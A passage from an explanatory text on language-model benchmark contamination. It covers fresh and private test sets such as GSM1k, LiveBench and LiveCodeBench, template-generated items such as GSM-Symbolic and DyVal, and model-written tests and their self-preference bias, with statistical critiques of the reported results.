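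Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no gap. With about 1,200 or 1,300 problems in each set, a gap of up to 3 points could easily be due to chance for a model scoring near 80%. The largest gaps are much larger than that, and a consistent gap across a family of models is stronger evidence than a gap in a single model.

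The cause of the gaps is less clear. If memorising GSM8K had caused them, the models with the largest gaps should also assign its text the highest probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation of 0.36. Of the models they checked, Mixtral-8x22B assigned GSM8K the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their gaps were similar. The Llemma models had been trained on a few GSM8K problems but showed hardly any gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions explain some of the gaps, but that developers may also have collected similar training problems or kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

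A model that scores lower on new problems may still be able to do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k but solved more than half of the new problems.

The lack of a gap among the leading models is just as hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they trained on GSM8K, or that their developers may have filtered the data more carefully. They favour the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. The limit on inflation also supports this explanation, since a model that would have solved 95% of GSM8K without exposure can gain at most 5 points from it. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a strong model hadn't trained on the benchmark. GSM1k is also so similar to GSM8K that practice on leaked problems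 may raise scores on both, as happened with the MuSR murder mysteries.

Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to several companies to test their models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on it, but held back some spare problems in case they did. If a later model did much better on the 1,205 test problems than on the spares, that would reveal a leak. At most 170 spares had passed every check, so with scores near 90%, a leak would have to add about 5 points to be distinguishable from chance. The researchers also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Outsiders could then check the items, but the items would no longer be secret.

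### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

If secrecy keeps scores from inflating, private benchmarks should take longer to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues tested this on their 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They advise benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone.

However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy cut the share of saturated benchmarks from half to a quarter, two or more of the four private ones would still be saturated 26% of the time, and the study would find no benefit. Its result is therefore consistent with secrecy helping a lot. A benchmark can also saturate because models have learned the skill it tests, which secrecy can't and shouldn't prevent.

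A benchmark's age and number of items predicted saturation more consistently. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend wasn't statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for familiar tests, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Older benchmarks were also designed for weaker models, which could explain the pattern without any leak or optimisation.

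### LiveBench

A benchmark that relies on recent items needs a steady supply of new ones with reliable answers. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) takes such items from recent mathematics competitions, scientific abstracts, news articles, film plots and public datasets. It also includes harder versions of older reasoning tasks.

Many of its tasks avoid the oracle problem by altering a text and asking the model to restore it. In the typo task, a program adds misspellings to a recent, correctly spelled abstract, turning "introduce" into "inctroduce" and "model" into "modle". The correct answer is the original abstract. In another task, the program shuffles the sentences of a new film's plot summary and the model has to put them back in order. A computer can score both tasks without a judge model. The texts must be recent because a model trained on the original text could recall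 the answer.

The LiveBench team planned to replace about a sixth of the benchmark's 1,000 questions each month and to keep the new ones private for a month, sharing them only with the companies whose models were being tested. Someone who downloads the benchmark therefore doesn't get questions that are both new and private. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's version of LiveBench, which anyone can run, confirms that the team delays publishing the latest questions.

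If each update removed the oldest sixth of the tasks, the whole test would change every six months. But White and colleagues also choose which tasks to replace by how easy they are for current models, so a hard task can stay longer. Their second update replaced 132 questions, somewhat fewer than a sixth.

LiveBench no longer separates the leading models well. When Akhtar and colleagues collected its scores, the best model got about 79% and the top five were within 1.1 points of each other. Even with 1,000 questions, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation because the models clustered well below a perfect score.

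### LiveCodeBench

Programming contests supply new problems that thousands of participants have already checked. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to copy problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and record the date of each contest. Evaluators can then limit a test to problems that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

Filters remove problems with images and those that can't be scored by comparing outputs. For example, a problem that accepts any valid route through a maze would need a special checking program. The filters look for telltale words, so they can miss some of these problems. The filters also remove problems that the contest sites rate as too hard for current models.

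The scoring program runs each solution on hidden tests and accepts it only if it passes all of them. The tests come from the contest site where possible. Otherwise GPT-4 Turbo writes a program that generates inputs fitting the problem's rules. Each problem has more than 18 tests on average.

By 2026 models had little room left to improve on the benchmark. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard from an independent testing company, with 90.5%. Another 35 models scored between 85% and 90%, including the small GPT-5 Mini at 86.6%. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 82.6%. The test has about 1,000 problems, so a lead of less than 2 points near the top is weak evidence of a real difference. Vals AI has archived the test as saturated and no longer runs new models on it, although models still did poorly on the hardest problems.

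Updates had also slowed, and the contest dates protect against leaks only while somebody keeps adding problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, version 6 was still the latest public release in July 2026. Its problems end in 2025, so many current models could have trained on all of them.

### Renewing tests built from software projects

Real software projects could supply newer programming tasks, since GitHub records when developers submit each fix. A benchmark could take only bugs fixed after a model's training cutoff and, like SWE-bench, reuse the developers' tests. But users may have discussed a bug and its solution for months before anyone submitted the fix. Selecting bugs by the date they were reported is therefore safer, though it leaves fewer tasks.

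These tasks are also much harder to check automatically than contest problems, as the repairs to SWE-Bench Pro showed. If a program added tasks every month without that kind of review, the new tasks would have the same faults.

### Predicting newly published text

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well a model predicts newly published text instead of asking it questions. The correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to write an answer key. The method also suits base models, which have only been pretrained and often don't follow instructions.

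The method uses a link between prediction and file compression. If a model gives a token probability p, an ideal compression program needs −log₂ p bits to store it, so likely tokens take less space. The score is

compression rate = 100 × (total of −log₂ p over all tokens) / (8 × number of bytes)

The 8 is there because a byte is 8 bits. A five-byte token normally takes 40 bits. If the model gives it a probability of 1/16, the ideal program needs 4 bits, for a compression rate of 10%. Lower rates mean better prediction. Dividing by the number of bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

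For the July 2026 test, Tan and colleagues collected 500 samples in each of 14 categories, including fiction, news, scientific papers and source code. They removed very short texts and near-duplicates, then tested 80 models. The table shows compression rates for a few of them.

| Model | English fiction | Non-English encyclopedia | Mathematics papers | C++ code | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
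| Gemma 4 31B | 9.17% | 6.09% | 5.98% | 3.16% | 6.00% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 9.73% | 7.49% | 5.78% | 3.33% | 6.24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.89% | 7.45% | 6.36% | 3.94% | 6.79% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 12.52% | 11.47% | 7.81% | 5.42% | 8.62% |
| Falcon-H1 0.5B | 12.96% | 18.95% | 8.18% | 6.20% | 9.88% |

Larger models generally predict better, but the languages and subjects in the training data also matter. Falcon-H1 does especially badly on the non-English encyclopedia, for instance. The test needs token probabilities, which rules out most leading commercial models.

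Its main weakness is construct validity, because predicting a news article is a different task from solving a problem or following an instruction. Tan and colleagues answer that models with lower compression rates also tend to score higher on MMLU. This is some support, but larger models usually do better on both, and MMLU is an old public benchmark with contamination problems.

### Why a recent item may not be clean

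A model's score on items that appeared after its training cutoff is sure to be free of contamination only if the cutoff covers all of the training data and the model can't search the web during the test. The published cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, doesn't cover all of its training data. When a developer hasn't published a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. This is safer, because training has to end before release, but it leaves fewer problems for testing a new model.

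A new item can also contain old content. A news article may repeat paragraphs from last year's coverage, and a programmer may paste old code into a new project. Contest problems often reuse well-known methods with a different story. *Soft Contamination* found equivalents in the training data for most of the CodeForces problems it checked, so a new problem might have one too.

Tan and colleagues accept that recency alone doesn't guarantee a clean test. They remove near-duplicates from their collection, but they can't compare it with training data that developers keep secret. Even a small amount of copied text could matter. Gemma 4 31B's average compression rate is about 4% lower than Qwen3.5 35B-A3B's. Old passages could account for that whole lead if they made up 4% of the text and only Gemma had memorised them well enough to predict them almost perfectly.

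### What a drop after the cutoff shows

If leaked items raise scores, a model should do worse on items published after its training cutoff. Jain and colleagues found this pattern on LeetCode problems. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters, released in September 2023, did much worse on problems published after August 2023. GPT-4o's score fell around its official cutoff in late 2023.

A drop could also mean that the later problems were harder. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems from before its cutoff and 45% of those from after it. To find out why, an evaluator can give the same problems to a model with a later cutoff. If that model also falls from 60% to 45% at the same date, the problems probably got harder. If it falls only to 57%, greater difficulty explains about 3 points of the first model's 15-point drop, and leaks are a likely explanation for the other 12.

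The LeetCode results fit the leak explanation better, because the models' scores fell at different dates, each close to the model's own cutoff or release. A general rise in difficulty would have affected them all at the same time. Still, each two-month window had only about 40 LeetCode problems. At a score of 50%, that gives a standard error of 8 points, so a low score in one window is weak evidence. Evaluators can also control for difficulty by comparing old and new problems that have the same rating on the contest sites.

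White and colleagues also cite a study of Codeforces problems by Roberts and colleagues. Models did much worse on problems published after their training cutoffs, and among earlier problems, they did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub. Memorisation would produce this pattern. But people may also post more solutions to easy problems, so the number of copies can't be treated as the cause without controlling for difficulty.

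Comparisons over time are harder to interpret when questions depend on current knowledge. A model asked about a software version released after its cutoff may fail because its training data doesn't cover that version, even if no earlier questions leaked. The knowledge needed to solve contest problems changes less, so they are better suited to looking for leaks.

### The cost of renewal and of comparing months

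New items are expensive when people write them. GSM1k's writers produced 2,108 problems to get 1,205 usable ones. LiveBench's programs can make new typo questions from the latest abstracts almost for free, but running the models on them still costs money. White and colleagues planned to test up to 50 models on about 200 new questions a month, which comes to as many as 10,000 answers. They limit the leaderboard to the best or most popular models to keep this affordable.

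Automation can make test items very cheap to produce. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a benchmark of questions about images. The system finds recent pictures, has models write questions about them, and checks the answers with software tools. An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. In a manual check, 96% of the answers were correct. If that rate holds for all 5,900 new items, more than 200 have wrong answers.

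An updated benchmark also has to measure the same thing as the old one. Liu and colleagues compared six models on the original and updated versions of their test. The models' average scores on the two versions correlated at 0.89, but with only six models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.99. For scores on individual tasks, the correlation was only 0.52. The update seems to have roughly preserved the overall ranking but changed which tasks each model did well on.

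A model's LiveBench score can change even if the model doesn't, because the benchmark's makers deliberately replace easy tasks. If a model scores 95% on the sixth of the questions being replaced and 60% on the new ones, its total falls by almost 6 points. The subjects have also changed, from six categories at launch to the seven listed in *Position*, a 2026 analysis of leaderboard results. A model that scored 70% two years ago and one that scores 70% today may therefore have very different abilities.

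Even two scores with the same version number may not be comparable. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* reports 67.9% on LiveCodeBench version 6, using only problems from August 2024 to May 2025, whereas Vals AI describes version 6 as starting in May 2023. Nous Research's starting model scored 60.8% on the same problems as NousCoder-14B, so comparing those two scores is sound, but comparing the 67.9% with scores on Vals AI's leaderboard would be misleading.

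Evaluators can keep scores comparable across benchmark versions by running every model on the new items, as LiveBench does for the models it keeps on its leaderboard. This becomes expensive as the number of models grows, and impossible for old models that companies have withdrawn. Evaluators can also keep some old items in each new version and use the scores on those to adjust for changes in difficulty. But newer models are more likely to have been trained on the old items than on the new ones, so a leak could make the new items look harder than they are.

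## Items generated from templates and rules

Creating new items is laborious mainly because somebody has to find the correct answer to each one. A program can avoid this work by choosing the numbers in a question and putting them into a formula that a person has already worked out. This produces the answer along with the question, so no separate oracle is needed. The test can then check whether a model's answer is correct, whereas a metamorphic relation shows only whether two answers are consistent.

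### One template, worked through

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. In one template, reprinted in *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026), the model has to say how long a cook takes to peel and sauté some food.

| Variable | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Name | Sophia, Claire, Sarah and others |
| Food | shrimps, onions, clams and others |
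| N1, pieces peeled per minute | 4 to 15 |
| N2, pieces sautéed per batch | 20 to 50, in steps of 5 |
| T, minutes per batch | 5 to 20 |
| TOTAL, pieces of food | 60 to 200, in steps of 10 |

The answer is

TOTAL/N1 + (TOTAL/N2) × T

If Sophia peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes, 120 shrimps take her 20 + 4 × 10 = 60 minutes. The template also requires that N1 and N2 divide TOTAL exactly. Without this constraint, the program could generate a question about 70 shrimps in batches of 20. Sophia would need four batches, but the formula would give 3.5.

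The ranges allow 20,160 combinations of numbers, and 2,096 of them satisfy the constraint. With ten names and ten foods, that makes 209,600 questions. But they all require the same two divisions, one multiplication and one addition, so a model that has learned the formula needs only reliable arithmetic to solve them. The variants also share any flaw in the template. This formula assumes that Sophia finishes peeling before she starts cooking, but she would finish sooner if she peeled the second batch while the first was in the pan.

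Adding variants of the same template also improves statistical precision less than adding independent items. Suppose a benchmark has 100 templates with 50 variants each, and a model's results on any two variants of one template have a correlation of 0.5. The 5,000 items then give about the same precision as 196 independent ones. At a score of 80%, the standard error is 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 for 5,000 independent items.

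### DyVal: building the solution first

A template fixes the steps of the solution and varies the details. *DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) varies the steps too. Its program builds each problem from a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arithmetic problem takes four steps.

1. The program draws a tree-shaped graph, for example with four starting points that feed into two middle points, which feed into one final point.
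2. It gives the starting points random values, say a = 3, b = 5, c = 6 and d = 2, and the other points random operations, say e = a + b, f = c − d and g = e × f.
3. It works through the graph to get e = 8, f = 4 and the answer, g = 32.
4. It describes each point in a stock sentence, such as "The value of a is 3", and asks for the value of g.

Two settings control most of the difficulty. Depth is the number of layers in the graph, and width is the number of values that feed into each operation.

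| Level | Depth | Width | Starting values | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| D3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| D4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The program can also add extra arrows, insert irrelevant statements, or describe the points in a random order. Greater depth hurt GPT-3.5 the most, probably because an early mistake carries through every later step.

Repeats are very unlikely in large graphs. If there are k possible operations and n possible starting values, two random graphs with x operations and y starting values are identical with probability

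P = 1/(kˣ × nʸ)

With six operations and ten values, the chance that two generated problems are the same is about one in 28 trillion at level D4 but one in 600 at level D1. Zhu and colleagues generated 500 items per test, so a D1 arithmetic test would have contained only about 340 different problems, ignoring differences in wording.

Difficulty settings can also reach a limit. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can edit the internal numbers of a neural network, multiplies each difficulty setting by a constant factor at every level, using the formula v(L) = v₀ × gᴸ. In one task, the agent must trace a signal through 3 layers at level 1 and 9 at level 2. Level 3 would require 27, but the network size is currently capped at 24, so the growth stops there.

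On DyVal's seven tasks, the models of 2023 mostly did much worse at D4 than at D1. Three small models that had done well on older benchmarks scored 0 on every task. Zhu and colleagues suggest contamination or poor training data as the reason, but a formatting failure seems more likely. Models had to put their answers between special brackets, and the scores of 0 suggest that these three didn't, since guessing would have scored about 50% on the two tasks with only true-or-false answers.

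### The drops on GSM-Symbolic in 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, generated 50 variants from each of their 100 templates and tested 25 models. They also made harder versions with extra clauses that changed the calculation, and a version called NoOp with an added clause meant not to affect the answer. In one NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

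| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in the problems lowered the models' accuracy more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning, and the paper became a standard citation for that view.

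The drops in the third column are weak evidence for it. A score of 88% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a fall of 6 points could be chance. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov compared the two scores for each model and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did worse on the variants and one did better. Their test ignored that both sets of problems came from the same templates, so it could have missed real drops. Taking all the models together, they found weak evidence of a decline.

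Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and accounted for the shared templates. Eight models showed a significant change, whereas chance alone would produce about one. But the variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Ivanova and colleagues had noticed the same problem in a template about toys, where the total was 62 in the original but ranged from 100 to 500 in the variants. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points, while its score across the benchmark fell by 5.9.

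Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that their own test, which treats the score on the original problems as fixed, found significant drops for most models. They accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

### What newer models do

The drop on NoOp was far too large to be chance, but ambiguous questions may explain much of it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Apple hadn't released the NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant clauses. GPT-5.5 checked whether they were irrelevant and approved only 117 of 945. One rejected clause mentioned that three of a basketball player's three-point shots had later been counted as two-pointers, which could change the total.

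On all 945 problems, the drop was about as large as in 2024. On the 117 approved ones, it was between 0 and 2 points for every model, including the older GPT-4o, so better questions explain the recovery more than better models do. With only 117 problems, a drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed, and a model may tend to approve the clauses that other models find easy to ignore. Some of the original failures also look like real mistakes, since small kiwis should still be counted. Even so, the large drops measured in 2024 are not an accurate description of 2026 models.

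Random variants can still make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model fails on 1% of a template's variants, a sample of 50 will contain none of the failures about 60% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues therefore search for hard variants by measuring how far a model's internal state while answering differs from its state on correctly solved variants, then repeatedly changing names and numbers to increase that distance. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 9.0% below its GSM8K baseline on the variants this search explored, compared with 2.2% below on random ones. Because the search deliberately looks for failures, accuracy on its variants isn't an estimate of ordinary accuracy. The study tested only older open models.

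Some newer rule-based tests were hard even for recent models. GPT-5.5 solved 60.9% of the 1,120 items in *MechReasoner* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical mechanisms. On 108 abstract puzzles from *A2RBench* (2026), GPT-5 scored 38% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 23%. GPT-5 used about three times as many tokens per puzzle, so its higher score may reflect the extra computation rather than greater capability.

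### Publishing questions that models can't learn from

Templates deal with leaks by replacing the leaked items. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose keeping the same items but publishing them in a form that a model can answer and can't learn from. Let D be the questions in plain text, φ a transformation and M a model. The published dataset φ(D) is contamination-resistant if it meets two conditions:

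- M can still perform the task when it receives φ(D).
- No training step on φ(D) improves the model's general performance.

Recovering D from φ(D) should be too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile, and the model should answer φ(D) much as it would answer D. Testers should also be able to convert φ(D) for use with other models.

The proposed construction depends on how a transformer, the design behind most language models, reads a prompt. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in a cache that the model uses when processing later tokens. After reading a question, the model can write its answer without the text, using only this cache and the last token's state just before the final layer. Ordinary training requires the text because the model learns by predicting each token of it.

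Al-Lawati and colleagues propose that benchmark makers run their questions through a widely used "anchor" model and publish its cache and final state, along with the answers in plain text. To test a different model, an evaluator would translate the cache and state into that model's internal format. They cite experiments in which researchers joined parts of different networks with little loss of performance, but they report no trial of the whole method on a benchmark.

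The construction probably does not meet the definition. Researchers have already recovered text from such caches, although their attacks work much less well on newer designs. A simpler attack also seems possible. Anyone with the anchor model could load the cache and ask the model to repeat the question, which it should often be able to do if the cache works as well as the text. Al-Lawati and colleagues mention withholding the anchor model's weights, which would prevent this but would make testers depend on whoever holds them. A developer could also keep the cache fixed and train a model to produce the published answer from it, without seeing the question. The method would therefore protect against accidental collection more than against deliberate misuse, as encryption does.

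The format would have other drawbacks. Outsiders couldn't read the questions to check for errors, and imperfect translation could lower the scores of models that differ most from the anchor. For Llama 2 7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes with heavy compression. The format also suits single questions better than conversations or agent tasks, where each step depends on what the model did before.

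### Exact answers and narrow tests

A formula can supply the answer only if whoever writes the template has already settled everything that would otherwise need judgement. In *MechReasoner*, a conventional program that reads the prompts and applies the benchmark's public rules solves all 1,120 items. This is good evidence that the answers follow from the rules, but it also means that a system can get full marks with no ability beyond reading those prompts and applying those rules.

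More natural wording would make such a test broader but harder to check. Zhu and colleagues considered having GPT-4 turn their graphs into stories, but left this for later because they couldn't easily verify that the stories made sense. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses models to write questions around a solution graph, so it needs further models to check the result.

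### Training on a published generator

Anyone can use a published generator to make training data. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on problems from their own generator, DyVal, and the model improved on new problems of the same difficulty, on harder ones, and on existing benchmarks including GSM8K.

Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on variants from 70% of their GSM-Symbolic templates and tested it on templates it hadn't seen. Its accuracy rose from 69% to 83% after training on the hardest variants, and to 73% after training on the easiest. The test covered only about 15 templates, so these figures are imprecise. Still, they suggest that holding back some of the variants isn't enough to keep a test independent of the training data, and that holding back whole templates may not be enough either.

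Training on generated variants doesn't always improve performance on harder problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 variants with one extra clause. The model became slightly better at other problems with one extra clause and worse at problems with two. This resembles the shallow generalization that researchers found with semantic duplicates.

### What success on fresh instances shows

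When there are far too many possible instances to memorise, a model that can solve every new one has learned the task, even if it practised on similar ones. DyVal's D4 problems meet this condition, but the shrimp template has only 2,096 number combinations, and a developer could train a model on all of them.

Generated items can also provide strong evidence of mastery. If a model solves 300 randomly generated instances without a mistake, its error rate on instances drawn in the same way is very probably below 1%. This holds even if its developer trained it on instances from the same generator.

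But that result applies only to problems the generator can produce. A model that solves every version of the shrimp problem may still fail if two cooks share the peeling, or if the question leaves out the batch size and the right answer is to point that out. More variants from the same template can't show whether the skill extends to such cases.

Changing the problem itself is a better test, though its results are harder to interpret. *AlgoBench* (2026) alters existing programming problems and compares scores on both versions. GPT-4o scored 38.2 points lower on the altered versions for problems from 2020, and 23.1 points lower for problems from 2024. *AlgoBench* treats the gap as a measure of how much memorisation can contribute to the score. But GPT-4o's official training cutoff is in late 2023, so leaked copies are an unlikely explanation for the 23-point drop. Either the altered problems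 were harder, or GPT-4o had trouble adapting methods it knew. Only the extra 15-point drop on the 2020 problems looks like an effect of exposure. It comes from higher scores on the original 2020 problems, since GPT-4o scored about the same on the altered problems from both years (44% for 2020 and 41% for 2024).

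## Items written by language models

A language model can write a question about almost anything in ordinary prose, often for less than a dollar, while templates are limited to the kinds of questions their writers foresaw. But without a formula to guarantee the answer, the tester needs some other reason to trust the answer key.

Researchers have used language models to write tests since at least December 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on models that tell users what they want to hear, still cites it.

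### From a textbook chapter to a question

Islam and colleagues, whose fine-grained benchmarks cover machine learning and finance, follow the usual steps.

1. Choose a topic or document. Experts picked five textbooks, which had 84 usable chapters.
2. Draft a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro summarised each chapter, worked out a solution in several steps, and then wrote a multiple-choice question with that solution.
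3. Check the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 checked each step of the solution and made sure that only one option was correct.
4. Filter the questions. Gemini had up to three attempts to repair a rejected question. A program then compared embeddings to remove near-duplicates.
5. Estimate the difficulty. In early trials, the easy and medium questions hardly separated the models, so the researchers kept only the hard ones.
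6. Check a sample by hand. Two experts spent 118 hours on this, or about 24 minutes per question.

The result was 1,854 questions for $515, or 28 cents each. In random samples, the experts found wrong answers to 3 of 100 questions on machine learning, none of 80 on corporate finance and none of 22 on personal finance. The combined error rate was 1.5% (95% interval about 0.3% to 4.3%), lower than Gema and colleagues' estimate for MMLU. But only one expert reviewed each subject, and a sample of 22 without errors is compatible with an error rate above 10%.

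Each question belongs to a chapter, so the results can show where a model is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on recommender systems, but their scores were far apart on online learning, in which a program learns from data that arrives piece by piece. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B did well in most areas but was the worst of the open models on online learning. Results for single chapters are less reliable because the machine learning test has only about 18 questions per chapter, which gives a standard error of about 11 points at a score of 70%.

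### AutoBencher

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) has GPT-4 choose the topics as well as write the questions. In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics within a subject such as history, reads Wikipedia articles about them, and writes 50 questions per topic. Another model answers without seeing the articles, and GPT-4 uses the scores to propose harder topics. After eight rounds, the program picks the topic whose questions best combine difficulty, a wide spread of scores across models, and a ranking of models that differs from that of existing tests.

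A run costs about $15, and the researchers produced around 4,000 items in six subjects. Crowdworkers found errors in 5% of the items, from 3% in mathematics and economics to about 7% in history and science. The table shows the share of questions that the best model got wrong.

| Subject | Tests written by people | AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.6% | 51.4% |
| History | 10.3% | 44.0% |
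| Economics | 5.6% | 32.1% |
| Science | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| Questions in several languages | 60.6% | 11.3% |

The questions in several languages were much easier than the existing ones, although Li and colleagues write that the improvement held in every subject.

The new items revealed unexpected gaps in knowledge. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests but sixteenth on Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production. OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, rose from eighth to second. Because the program looks for surprising topics, these results don't show how common such gaps are.

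### Can a model write a test that a stronger model fails?

There is a simple argument that a language model can't write a test that a stronger model would fail. The weaker model can write a correct answer key only for questions it can solve, and the stronger model can solve all of those too.

Li and colleagues accept that this is true of a model that writes questions from memory. They cite LM-Examiner, an earlier system that worked this way. ChatGPT scored over 97% on its questions.

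But a model can know an answer without being able to find it from the question alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 took the tests they had written and checked for Islam and colleagues. Even the best model got 28% of the machine learning questions wrong, 32% of those on corporate finance and 50% of those on personal finance. Faulty answer keys don't explain these errors. The experts examined 88 questions that at least one of the two models had got wrong, and found only two wrong keys. A much stronger model might pass these tests, however.

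The assumption that stronger models can solve everything weaker ones can is also doubtful, as Gemini Pro's result on Fordism suggests. There are at least four ways for a model that writes a question to have information it could not derive from the question itself.

A test item can be built backwards from its answer. Multiplying 7,919 by 6,841 to get 54,173,879 is easy, but finding the two factors from the product is much harder. Islam and colleagues use a milder version of this method, in which Gemini writes the solution first and the solver has to work out which steps to take. The method suits problems that are easier to construct than to solve. It can't test whether a model can answer questions that nobody has answered yet, or handle tasks with no single right answer, such as weighing conflicting evidence.

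A language model can write hard questions by working from a document that the solver can't see. ChatGPT scored only about 60% on AutoBencher's questions, many of which GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia articles. Such questions mainly test whether the solver remembers the facts in the article, rather than how well it reasons, and most of the difficulty disappears if the solver can search the web.

**Checking the answer by execution or formal proof.** For each mathematics question in AutoBencher, GPT-4 also writes a Python program, and the program's output becomes the answer key. The model being tested can't use Python, so some questions may be hard only because they require long calculations by hand. Liu and colleagues use a similar check for their questions about images. One model writes a question, an answer and a plan for finding the answer with software tools. Another model, which can't see the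 image, has to reach the same answer from the tools' output. A proof checker could also confirm the answers to some mathematical questions. These checks can show that a calculation or proof is correct, but someone still has to check that it matches the wording of the question. They also can't be used to test abilities that no program can verify, such as explaining something clearly.

One way to write a hard problem is to combine many easy steps. The writer can check 20 steps one at a time, while the solver has to get all of them right in one attempt. If the solver gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve only 67% of such problems. Islam and colleagues note that longer solutions would make their questions harder, but they didn't explore this much. These problems test reliability over many steps, not the ability to find a single difficult idea. They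 also become easy as models improve, since a solver that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will solve 98% of them.

The original argument still applies when a model writes a question from memory, nothing checks its answer, and the question depends on an insight the model lacks. Testers then need someone else who knows the answer.

### Models do better on tests they wrote

A hard test can still favour the model that wrote it. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this with seven models that each wrote tests and took the others' tests. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of all seven on the same test. They then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a test written by people.

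On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own mathematics test and 0.058 higher on its own language test. If the seven models average 60% on a mathematics test, a bias of 0.103 adds about 6 points to the score of the model that wrote it. The comparison is weakened, however, because some of the models seem to have trained on the human-written tests, which raised their scores there and made them look worse on the new tests by comparison.

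Yuan and colleagues also estimated three causes of the bias separately. Wrong answer keys had the largest effect, because a model that makes a mistake when it writes the key often makes the same mistake when it takes the test. For mathematics, this effect was 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the choice of questions and 0.021 for the style of writing. (The three add up to more than the total because they overlap.)

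The countermeasure is to combine tests written by several models. In *Silencer*, the models share their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and compare answers before the answer key is fixed. A program then gives more weight to the tests whose results agree best with those of the combined test. This method reduced the bias to almost zero and raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833, but it can't remove errors that all the models share.

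The bias can grow when the model that writes a test also grades the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, translate one another's texts into English and grade the translations. On average, each model ranked first on its own test. The table shows how many places higher a model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests, with ranks from 1 to 3.

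| Model | Separate program grades | Model grades its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

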